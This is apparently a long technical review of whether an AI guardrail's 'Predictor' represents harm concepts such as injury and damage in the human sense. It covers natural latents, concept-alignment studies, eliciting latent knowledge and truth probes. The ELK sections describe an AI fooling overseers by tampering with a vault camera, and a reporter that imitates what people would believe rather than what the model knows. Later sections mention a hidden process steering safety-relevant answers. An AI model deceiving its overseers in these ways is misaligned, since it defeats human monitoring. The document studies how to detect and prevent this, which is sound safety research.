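The concept "injured" does worse on mediation. Suppose every injury is either minor or serious, and a hospital note and an employer's report each show which. The two documents are still correlated among injured workers, because a serious injury appears as serious in both. The natural latent here has three values, which are none, minor and serious, and "injured" groups the last two together. Because "injured" is redundant, the theorem guarantees that it can be recovered from any model that explains the documents, but the same is true of "seriously injured". The mathematics doesn't favour either as the meaning of "injury", so a Predictor could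 have exactly the right three-valued latent and still draw the line between injured and uninjured in the wrong place.

Injuries that leave few traces are a bigger problem. Suppose 10% of the workers in a dataset were injured, and 1% of those injured never saw a doctor. The data consist of hospital notes and insurance claims. Every treated injury produces both documents, and nothing else produces either. "Injury" then fails to meet both conditions exactly, because neither document records untreated injuries. "Treated injury" does meet them exactly, so for this dataset the theory favours it, even though it is the wrong reading.

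The difference between "injury" and "treated injury" would have little effect on the error bound. Before anyone looks at the documents, the uncertainty about whether a given worker was injured is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether she had a treated injury reduces it to about 0.011 bits, so on average the two variables are almost interchangeable. But a guardrail that used "treated injury" would miss every untreated injury, including those of the workers who sleep next to the factory.

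Those workers' lungs and their memories of the night would each reveal what happened to them, so "injury" may well be natural over lungs and memories even though it is not natural over documents. The Predictor would have neither for these workers, but its data would include both a lung scan and a description of symptoms for many other patients.

Defenders of the hypothesis add that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. Solvent vapour harms lungs wherever people breathe it, but whether an injured person sees a doctor depends on local laws, wages and distances. A variable for injuries would therefore help to explain what happens in many more places than a variable for treated injuries. This is a good reason to expect a Predictor with broad data to represent injuries in general as well as treated ones. But when it applies that variable to a worker who leaves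 no documents, it is extrapolating from patients who left them, and the theorem does not cover that step.

### Damage depends on people

"Damage" fails the redundancy test if the observations are purely physical. Someone could tell that a wall has a hole from either the rubble beside it or a photograph of the wall, but not whether a burglar made the hole or a builder made it for a new window. "Hole" may be a natural latent over these observations, but to know whether the hole is damage, one also has to know who owns the wall and what they wanted to do with it.

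Damage also depends on a baseline, since it leaves something worse than it would otherwise have been. A dent in a new car is damage, but few people would call the same dent damage in a car about to be crushed for scrap.

If the observations include people's reactions, "damage" comes much closer to being redundant, because the owner's complaint and the repair company's invoice each show that the hole was unwelcome. But "damage that somebody complained about" then fits at least as well. An intruder who quietly deletes a company's backup files has done damage before anyone notices, and if the company never needs the files, nobody may ever complain.

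Designers can partly avoid this by including facts about people that are available before the event. A building plan, for example, shows whether the owner wanted a window. Together, the plan and the photograph show on the day the hole appears whether it is damage, and the owner's later reaction is a second, largely separate way to tell. "Damage" is most likely to qualify as a natural latent when the observations include people's purposes in advance, as they do here.

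The natural latents argument still fails where people disagree about what "harm" means, as governments do about whether wiping a database counts. The wider and narrower meanings would each have their own latent. Both might be perfectly recoverable from the data, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

### How closely models' concepts match people's

Researchers can partly test whether existing models have human-like concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the concepts of people and models using judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The objects came from a set of 1,854. The study collected about 4.7 million judgments from each of two models and compared them with a similar number in total from 12,340 people. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects,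 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

The researchers summarised the judgments of people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini with 66 dimensions each, such as how closely an object is related to food or to animals. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. With a looser cut-off of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. People made more use of colour and shape, and the models tended to divide things into narrower categories, such as frozen treats and hot drinks.

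Both models are now old, and objects are easier to compare than events such as injuries. An earlier study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. The models matched people well on emotion but less well on sensory and motor experience. That gap could matter for words such as "pain", although it was smaller for GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 had also learned from images.

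Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked inside models instead of asking them questions. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and represented each item by the numbers that a language model assigns to the word. They grouped the items into clusters by similarity and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. All of the more than 40 models tested did better than chance, and their best layers scored about 0.55. Size was not decisive, since BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

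The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between a model's numbers for "robin" and "bird" predicted these ratings poorly, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

A low correlation here, like people's differing judgments about finches, is weak evidence about which animals a person or model would call birds. The method may also understate how closely models' concepts match people's. When Du and colleagues tried both approaches on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those based on its internal numbers at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the difference was small (0.51 and 0.49). Tests of answers are more relevant to a guardrail, which uses the Predictor's answers, but neither study examined whether models and people agree about unusual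 injuries.

### Whether models converge with each other

If modeling the world well requires certain concepts, models should also become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that this happens even when one model learns from pictures and another from text, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Researchers test it by giving pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether the two models treat the same items as similar.

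*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on such tests by chance, because they have more internal numbers per item and more layers to search for the best match. The researchers estimated the size of this effect by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental. They then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images.

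| What the measure compares | Correlation with language ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Each item's ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The better the language model, the more closely its groupings of neighbouring items matched those of vision models, but there was little evidence that the overall patterns were converging. Two models might both place a burn close to a scald but still draw the line between injury and mere discomfort in different places.

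Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. They show that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the corrected measure of overall similarity still rose with model size. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. They also explain at least part of another negative result from 2026, in which agreement about neighbours collapsed on larger sets of items. An item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of a million are far more alike than its ten nearest in a set of a thousand, so models must agree about much finer differences in the larger set.

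Language models can score as highly similar without having learned anything about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models with random settings, and only 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is among those that give inflated scores, so these figures are better evidence against trusting raw scores than against convergence. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar wording. This suggests that most relied on which words tend to occur together. Such a model might place "injury" near "ambulance" but fail to connect it with an unfamiliar medical term for the same injury.

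*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while noting that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. For a harm predicate, what the models converge to matters more than whether they converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence cannot establish what a representation is about without a further criterion. Two Predictors that learned from the same hospital notes could agree perfectly because both had learned "treated injury" rather than harm.

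### Objections to the natural abstraction hypothesis

Critics object that which summaries are useful depends on the observer, an argument associated with posts such as *Abstractions are not Natural*. A creature the size of a bacterium, with different senses and needs, might have no use for the concepts "leg" or "wall". Current AI systems all learn from text, photographs and code made by people, so their concepts may resemble people's and each other's because of this common source, rather than because any observer of the world would have to form them.

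For familiar injuries, it makes no difference to a guardrail why the Predictor's concept of harm matches the human one. The reason could matter a great deal for the first patient whom doctors suspend by cooling, because existing uses of the word "harm" don't cover her case, but a concept based on how bodies work might.

Another objection is that there are too many natural latents. A summary of the features shared by members of an obscure microbe species could be a natural latent, although hardly anyone cares about it. Defenders reply that the latents that matter tend to be natural over large parts of the world, as the common features of cats are. This may help explain why people have a word for cats, but it is a poor way to choose what a guardrail should monitor. It could favor microbes, which are everywhere, over a harm that only three patients may ever suffer, such as losing the settings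 of their speech implants.

Defenders usually expect the things people care about to be natural, but are less confident that the values themselves are. On that view, lung function would probably have a counterpart in any good model of the human body, while "severe" harm might not. Designers could therefore replace "severe" with a specific percentage loss of lung function, though they would have to choose the percentage themselves.

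## Eliciting latent knowledge about harm

When someone asks whether a worker has lost a third of her lung function, a Predictor might answer by predicting what her doctor would write, even if it has a variable for lung function. Designers therefore have to check both that the world model contains a variable for the harm they mean and that the answer depends on that variable.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, concerns facts that a model uses to make its predictions but that the predictions don't show. It poses the problem of getting the model's answers about those facts to depend on the right variable.

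### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. An AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people.

Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast footage would look fine, so people would approve the plan. Yet the model could hardly forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond unless something in its calculations reflected the trick. Extra cameras would help against simple tricks, but an AI that searches through enough plans may find one that fools them all.

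To extract this information, designers add a reporter, a second output that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will then answer honestly about plans too complicated for people to follow.

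Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They assume that the model and the people who label the cases each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its causes. The labellers' net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The model's net might instead have a variable for every point in space. The first reporter, a direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and converts what it finds into one of the location values in the labellers' net. The second, a human simulator, uses only the actions and the forecast footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

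Both reporters score equally well on every case that the labellers judge correctly.

1. The label on such a case is both what happened and what the labeller believes happened.
2. The direct translator reports what the model represents as having happened, which matches the label if the model is right.
3. The human simulator reports what the labeller would believe, which also matches.
4. The training score depends only on whether answers match labels, so it can't favour either reporter.

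A direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, give different answers when a plan would fool a person, but nobody can reliably label those cases. Labelling mistakes also favour the simulator. If labellers miss 20 well-hidden thefts in 10,000 cases, a human simulator can still get a perfect score, while a direct translator loses points for correctly reporting those 20 thefts.

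In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems. They represent the environment as a graph of causes and effects, and let the training score depend only on things the evaluator can observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, every system that scores as well as possible under all conditions imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. For example, an engineer might correctly label simple programs as working or broken. A system trained on those labels could learn to recognise broken programs or to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference would appear only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as a Scientist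 AI.

The theorems cover only training methods that have no preference among systems that perform equally well, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. Designers might get around them by examining the network's internal calculations, or by finding a method that tends to produce honest reporters. The paper also defines an honest answer as the one that the system considers most probable. By that standard, a Predictor that put the chance of an injury at 30% could honestly answer "no", but a guardrail needs the probability itself.

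### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. The researchers want a method that works however a network reasons, so they reject a proposal after one plausible counterexample. A counterexample shows that the method could fail, but not that it usually would.

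Some proposals try to get better labels. In one, a trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and label the result herself. If she exploited one of a hundred software flaws and an observer checked only three others, her label would be right and the observer's wrong, so training would penalize a simulation of the observer. But training could then produce a simulation of a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws but would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

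AI assistants could help people learn that physics first. This could fail if acquiring knowledge by training a network takes less computation than acquiring it through science, even automated science. The vault's AI could then learn things that the best-informed people did not know, even with the same amount of computation.

Other proposals add a penalty to the training score:

```
choose the reporter that minimises

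    errors on labelled cases  +  λ · penalty
```

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Because both reporters make equally few errors, the penalty decides between them.

One option is to penalise length. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only an entry for each concept. Suppose a person's reasoning takes a million bits to describe, and the translator needs 100 entries of 1,000 bits each. The translator is then a tenth as long, so the penalty favours it. But if the model describes the world in such fine detail that each entry takes 20,000 bits, the translator needs two million bits and the penalty favours the simulator.

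A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. It is meant to favor the translator, which can reuse the model's calculations, over the simulator, which has to work through a person's reasoning. But if the model has ten trillion variables, looking up the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because honest translation might still be faster on a dataset of suitably difficult problems.

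Designers could also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the model's calculations to answer. A direct translator can report a theft as soon as the model has worked out that it will happen, but a human simulator has to wait for the footage. The penalty fails when a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged it, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although he may not have decided whether to steal it. A reporter that says "safe" whenever the diamond will be safe or people will believe that it is can therefore answer sooner than a direct translator.

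Another penalty would apply to reporters that work with many different models. A translator interprets one model's variables, so it would produce nonsense if those variables changed. A simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any model. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected model and outputting nonsense if it found a different one. This check is easy if the model has a short description.

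The most intricate proposal is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, that often corrupts the camera. The model expects tampering in 49% of these plans and a truly safe diamond in 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. People notice the step but don't know what it does. When the diamond looks safe, they think tampering and real safety are equally likely.

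| Among plans with this step | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | about 0.5% | under 1% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety hardly ever occur together, because a person who has found one explanation stops looking for the other. A penalty on this pattern would favour the translator. A counterexample is a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers, predicts which patterns would look suspicious and adjusts the answers to remove them. This might need a model only about twice as large as a person's, so it could still require less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive.

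Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works in every case. The Alignment Research Center later published a post with counterexamples to further proposals from other researchers.

### When translation is harder than simulation

The penalties on length and time fail if translating the model's variables takes more work than simulating a person. Whether it does depends on how much the model's ontology differs from the person's.

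People can't necessarily remove the difference by learning from the model. Suppose they adopted whatever beliefs best predicted the vault's footage and used them to label cases. If those beliefs included no concept of a diamond, people could use them to forecast footage but not to say whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example based on the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In their imaginary world, the model represents these rules and tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain these totals with a short list of objects, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

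A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object and has to compare it with the grid cell by cell, while a human simulator needs only people's rules about how objects move, collide and decay. If every object were a thousand times larger, the length of the patterns and the time needed to check them would grow a thousandfold, but people's rules would grow much less. For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore shorter and faster than the translator.

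"Injury" might be hard to translate for a similar reason. Injuries differ so much physically that a translator might need a long list of conditions, while a description of how a nurse uses the word might be much shorter. A Predictor trained mostly on people's words would also already be good at predicting what the nurse would say.

However, the translation would be short if injuries are a natural latent and the model has a compact variable for them. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may work mostly with human concepts. They worry less about a model whose concepts differ cleanly from ours, such as one that represents atoms instead of solid objects, than about one that differs in a messy way people couldn't describe as a set of concepts.

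"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits its problem to questions that have a clear answer for anyone who understands the situation. It illustrates the limit with miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. If ten guests catch flu at a party, a reporter should ideally tell believers in miasma that miasma was present, because something real does connect the cases. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should not blame miasma. But a wrong answer about miasma wouldn't count as a convincing failure, because the concept is too unclear. The question of whether a patient suspended by cooling is dead would also fall outside the problem.

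### An injury that nobody can detect

Suppose a factory uses a solvent that can scar the kidneys of people who live nearby. The scars cause no symptoms for decades and would show only in a tissue sample that nobody will take. Anyone who learned of the scars would call them an injury. No scientist knows about the effect, but a Predictor has found it by comparing thousands of autopsies with records of what nearby factories used. It predicts a 30% chance of scarring if the factory is granted the venting schedule it requested.

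A direct translator gives a 30% chance of an injury. A human simulator predicts what people could observe, which is nothing unusual, so it gives 0.1%, the normal rate for the neighbourhood. If the chance without the schedule is also 0.1%, the schedule raises the log-odds of H by 6.06 according to the direct translator and not at all according to the human simulator. The guardrail's threshold is 1, so it withholds the schedule if it relies on the direct translator and releases it if it relies on the human simulator.

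A Predictor whose "casualty" variable stands for register entries would also release it, but for a different reason. Even a completely faithful reporter would then give the wrong answer, because the variable it reads follows the register. An accident that is visible on camera but missing from the register shows the difference:

| How the system answers "Is there a casualty?" | Scarred kidneys that nobody can detect | A lost hand, on camera but not in the register |
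|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, variable follows injuries | Yes | Yes |
| Direct translator, variable follows the register | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |

A person who sees the missing hand would call it an injury without checking a register, so the human simulator gets this case right. Designers could use such cases to detect a variable that tracks the register, but not to detect a human simulator, which is wrong only in cases where the designers would be fooled too.

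The repairs differ too. If a Predictor simulates people, its world model already contains the information about the kidneys, and a better reporter could report it. If "casualty" follows the register, designers have to attach the word to the model's variable for injuries, or train the model further if it has none. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Their theorems therefore concern only whether the system reports its beliefs, and do not settle what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the system's model.

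The scars also have to leave a trace somewhere. If they had never appeared in anyone's autopsy, nothing would have led the Predictor to represent them, so no reporter could have revealed them.

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, factual syntax is meant to separate "a worker is injured" from "somebody would say that a worker is injured". Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a guardrail can work without a complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

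### Reading truth from a network's activity

Researchers have tried to read what a model represents as true from its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, instead of relying on its answers. They usually train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether a statement is true. A probe is a very small reporter, so it could in principle be a direct translator or something closer to a human simulator.

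In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It presents each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities make sense together:

```
loss = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]²  +  [ smaller of p(yes) and p(no) ]²
```

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The truth meets both conditions, since exactly one of the two answers is right. Burns and colleagues found that such probes could often answer ordinary questions correctly, even when prompts misled the model into giving wrong answers.

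Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other properties have the same structure. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the official register has an entry, a probe has zero loss if it gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. In their experiments, the method sometimes found a random word they had added to the text, or the opinion of a character mentioned in it, instead of the truth. The loss used in contrast-consistent search would therefore not favor a probe for "injured" over one for "recorded as injured".

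Mallen and colleagues tested more directly whether a probe can recover knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often still recover the right answers when his name appeared. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output does not give. But all three projects used questions, such as sums and simple facts, that people could already state and check.

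In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how well such probes carry over to different material, using four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes at every layer on true and false statements about which country a city is in, on counting tasks based on the same facts, and on arithmetic. The scores below are mainly for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one.

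| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (early layers) | The same kind of statement with "not" | About 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |
| Counting cities in lists of five | Other lists of five | 0.82 |
| Counting cities in lists of two | Lists of five | 0.57 |

The probes on early layers had apparently learned something about the sentence's wording rather than its truth. In later layers, probes trained on plain statements worked well on statements containing "not". The counting results are more worrying, because a probe trained on the easier lists missed most of the usable information about truth in the activations for lists of five. That information was there, since a probe trained on lists of five did fairly well on other lists of five. A designer who trained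 a probe on obvious injuries and used it on complicated ones could have the same problem.

Poulis and colleagues also found that adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt changed which direction in the activations separated true statements from false ones. They caution that the harder statements were also longer, and that their probes could find only linear patterns. People could check all of the statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more encouraging about how well probes generalise, but Poulis and colleagues say its results were strong for simple logical changes to a statement and weaker on large sets of general-knowledge questions.

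A probe can also stop working during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. They paired yes-or-no questions with both "yes" and "no" and trained a probe to tell the factual answers from the false ones. In a first test, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe then rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

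The probe might only have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe had to identify facts under both conditions. The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about its own consciousness, and another in which a chatbot endorses the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new probe still worked reasonably well on general science questions, but its ratings reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

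Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation sets up. If so, the probe was measuring something closer to what is true for the character than to what is true in the world. People could state all of these questions in ordinary language, though they might dispute the answers to some of those about consciousness. For a guardrail, the pattern of errors matters more than the average error rate. A probe for injuries could pass every general check and still give reversed answers about a factory that an agent had spent an hour describing as harmless.

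A more flexible approach is to translate activations into language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A designer could ask such an explainer about the neighbours' kidneys without first building a probe for kidney damage. But researchers need questions whose answers they know to train and score the explainer, so they can again test only for knowledge that people can already express. On those questions, an explainer that describes what a person would conclude could again score as well as one that describes what the model represents.

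## Naming latent variables in natural language

Researchers use probes and activation explainers to look for meaning in a network after training. Bengio proposes naming latent variables in ordinary language from the start. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) treat these variables as anonymous, so nobody knows where in the network to look for a belief. In a Scientist AI, the variable's name would be a sentence, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and a user could ask for its probability.

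A network could still attach a sentence to the wrong variable. For example, it could attach "the factory's emissions injure someone" to a variable that tracks recorded injuries rather than actual ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because training on a wide range of text should lead the network towards each sentence's ordinary meaning.

### From an assertion to its meaning

Their argument involves a second trained component, the Explainer. When the Predictor has to account for a record, the Explainer generates a few statements that might explain it, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Suppose the record is a note in which a nurse wrote "the fumes burned this man's lungs".

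1. Because the Explainer must propose the truth of the assertion, training can adjust the probability of "the fumes burned this man's lungs" as a fact about the world, even if nobody ever labels the claim true or false.
2. Facts usually explain records better than other assertions do. One fact can account for many records, and the world causes most of the beliefs that lead people to write them. Facts also constrain each other: the man's lungs can't be both burned and unharmed, although two people can make those two claims.
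3. Semantic anchoring requires the sentence to fit its paraphrases and translations, relevant measurements, and whatever follows from it or contradicts it. If the fumes burned his lungs, a breathing test should probably show it.
4. The same words name the fact and appear inside the nurse's claim. A network that gives them one meaning in both places has a shorter description than one that gives the fact a private meaning. A private meaning would have to earn back the extra length by predicting the data better.
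5. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor should therefore have semantic coverage, so that any remaining ambiguity appears as uncertainty and not as a confident misreading.

The argument also relies on sentences being made of familiar parts. A Predictor that had learned "solvent", "scar" and "kidney" could understand a sentence about a solvent that scars kidneys, even if nobody had written one before.

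Bengio and colleagues call a result a "theorem" or "proposition" only if it follows deductively from their definitions and requirements. They use "assumption" and "claim" where they rely on informal reasoning.

| Part of the argument | Label | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The Explainer proposes the truth of each assertion | Requirement | A rule that designers must implement |
| Facts play a central part in explaining records | Assumption | Informal argument |
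| Related evidence anchors meaning, and private meanings cost extra | Remark | An expectation, with no estimate of the cost |
| The Predictor has semantic coverage | Assumption | Informal argument |
| The Predictor is accurate | Claim | Follows if the assumptions hold |
| Confident mistakes become rare | Proposition | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior in deployment |
| Training seldom produces a dangerous Predictor | Theorem | Proved bound, which is small only if two further quantities are small |

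So no theorem shows that a sentence gets its intended meaning. Semantic coverage is a premise of the accuracy claim, and the definition of semantic coverage doesn't specify how much probability a reading needs to avoid being "confidently excluded". In the factory example, the guardrail would withhold the venting schedule only if the Predictor gave the intended reading a probability of at least about 1.5%. At 0.5%, the Predictor would still give that reading some probability, but the guardrail would let the schedule through.

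### Confident answers and withheld knowledge

In his talk on ELK, Bengio argues that a guardrail can be safe even if the Predictor doesn't report everything it has learned. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers true, false or unknown and is trained on statements whose truth is certain. As data and computing power increase, he argues, its confident answers should become reliable. At worst, it would give confident answers only where people could have worked them out, and would answer "unknown" about other things it had learned. A guardrail that refuses whenever the Predictor answers "unknown" would then lose some useful answers but would not release a dangerous one.

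Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio asks about its probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of an injury is below 1%" is definitely true or false even when the injury itself is uncertain, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. A designer has to leave a margin for the network's errors. If the Predictor's estimate is within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, a guardrail with a limit of 1% should accept only estimates below 0.6%.

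Bengio does not claim to have solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The network may have beliefs that it can't express in sentences, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a hidden process in its weights might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. For that case, they rely on their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

The asymmetry between confident and unsure answers helps only partly with the solvent that silently scars kidneys. If the Predictor has found the danger but answers "unknown", the guardrail withholds the venting schedule. But a human simulator would confidently put the probability of harm at 0.1%, and the guardrail would let the schedule through. Bengio's argument rules out that answer only if the Predictor converges to the posterior on this kind of question, which the paper assumes.

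The asymmetry gives no protection if "injury" has the wrong meaning. If a Predictor's variable tracks diagnosed injuries, its predictions about them can be correct, high-confidence and fully disclosed, and the guardrail will still release the schedule.

An audience member asked Bengio which part of the research programme might be hardest, and he named this problem. He said he had arguments that the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but could not completely rule out drift. He suggested checking that those meanings match the ones the same words have in an ordinary language model.

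### Harms that nobody has described

The requirement to consider the truth of each assertion applies only to statements somebody has made. Nobody has asserted that the solvent scars kidneys, so the Explainer doesn't have to propose it, but it may do so because scarring would explain the pattern in the autopsies. The words are familiar, so the Predictor has a good chance of giving the sentence its ordinary meaning.

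Familiar words help less with the three patients whose speech implants lost their settings. "The operation wiped the settings" is clear, but a reader can understand every word of "The operation caused three casualties" and still not be able to tell whether it is true, because nobody has used "casualty" for a case like this.

Bengio and colleagues say that the system should be uncertain or abstain when anchoring is weak. This is the right response, but the system would first have to detect that the anchoring is weak. "Casualty" appears in an enormous number of records, so the word has plenty of anchors overall, even though none is near this case. Bengio and colleagues don't offer a measure of anchoring that a designer could use to detect when a familiar word is being applied beyond the cases that gave it its meaning.

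A large number of records can also make a word seem better anchored than it is. Suppose a government announces 12 casualties after a flood, and 3,000 articles in 40 languages repeat the figure. The wording varies, but every article depends on one office's decision about whom to count. If the office left out people who never reached a hospital, every article leaves them out too. Communication acts carry information about their source and date, which could help the Predictor detect the copying. The Predictor would still need another source, such as a household survey, to learn about the people the office missed.

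### A second meaning that pays for itself

Sentences like "most injuries at this plant go unreported" are good evidence that "injury" doesn't always mean "reported injury". But in a safety report, "injuries fell by 4% last year" normally describes the recorded figures. A Predictor that understands English has to learn both uses of the word.

Suppose it takes 40 bits to state the rule that "injury" means "recorded injury" in safety reports. The rule saves an average of 0.1 bits per report, because the model no longer has to treat every undercount as a lie or a mistake. The savings offset the initial 40 bits after 400 reports, and after 10,000 the net saving is 960 bits. Learning the second meaning therefore improves compression once there are more than 400 reports.

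"The factory's emissions injure someone this month" resembles a line from a safety report. A Predictor that has learned two ordinary meanings of the sentence could therefore apply the wrong one and take H to mean recorded injuries. Paraphrases from other safety reports would not expose the mistake, because they use the same narrow sense.

Designers could deal with this particular ambiguity by adding "whether or not anyone records it" to H. A Predictor with semantic coverage would also give some weight to both meanings if the context were ambiguous. The penalty for a longer description provides neither remedy, and in this example it has already been offset.

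The assumption that facts explain more than assertions doesn't settle the matter either, because "an injury that a doctor treated" is also a fact. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework can't separate a causal model that calculates an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms from one that does the reverse. That ambiguity is harmless because the two figures always describe the same mass. But "an injury" and "an injury that a doctor treated" differ when an injury goes untreated, and the factory's guardrail needs to distinguish them in those cases.

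### Named variables that carry other information

Researchers have built networks with named internal variables. A concept bottleneck model estimates whether each concept on a list applies to an input, then uses those estimates to choose its final answer. A model that identifies birds might first estimate the probability that a bird has red wings and the probability that it has a long beak. People can inspect and correct these estimates.

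The names can be misleading, however. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a network that has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "4" and "5". If all ten digits are equally common, perfect yes-or-no answers about these concepts would identify a fifth of the digits and leave the network guessing about the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. But the network's first stage passes probabilities to the second. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so it might get 0.04 for "4", while a 0 might get 0.0001. The second stage can learn to treat 0.04 as a sign of an odd digit and 0.0001 as a sign of an even one.

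Researchers call this information leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes high accuracy on the final task with uninformative concepts, and leakage even with empty ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final answer, which it defines as

```
I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
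```

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, Y is the final answer, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Leakage means that the network's representation reveals more about the final answer than the true concept does.

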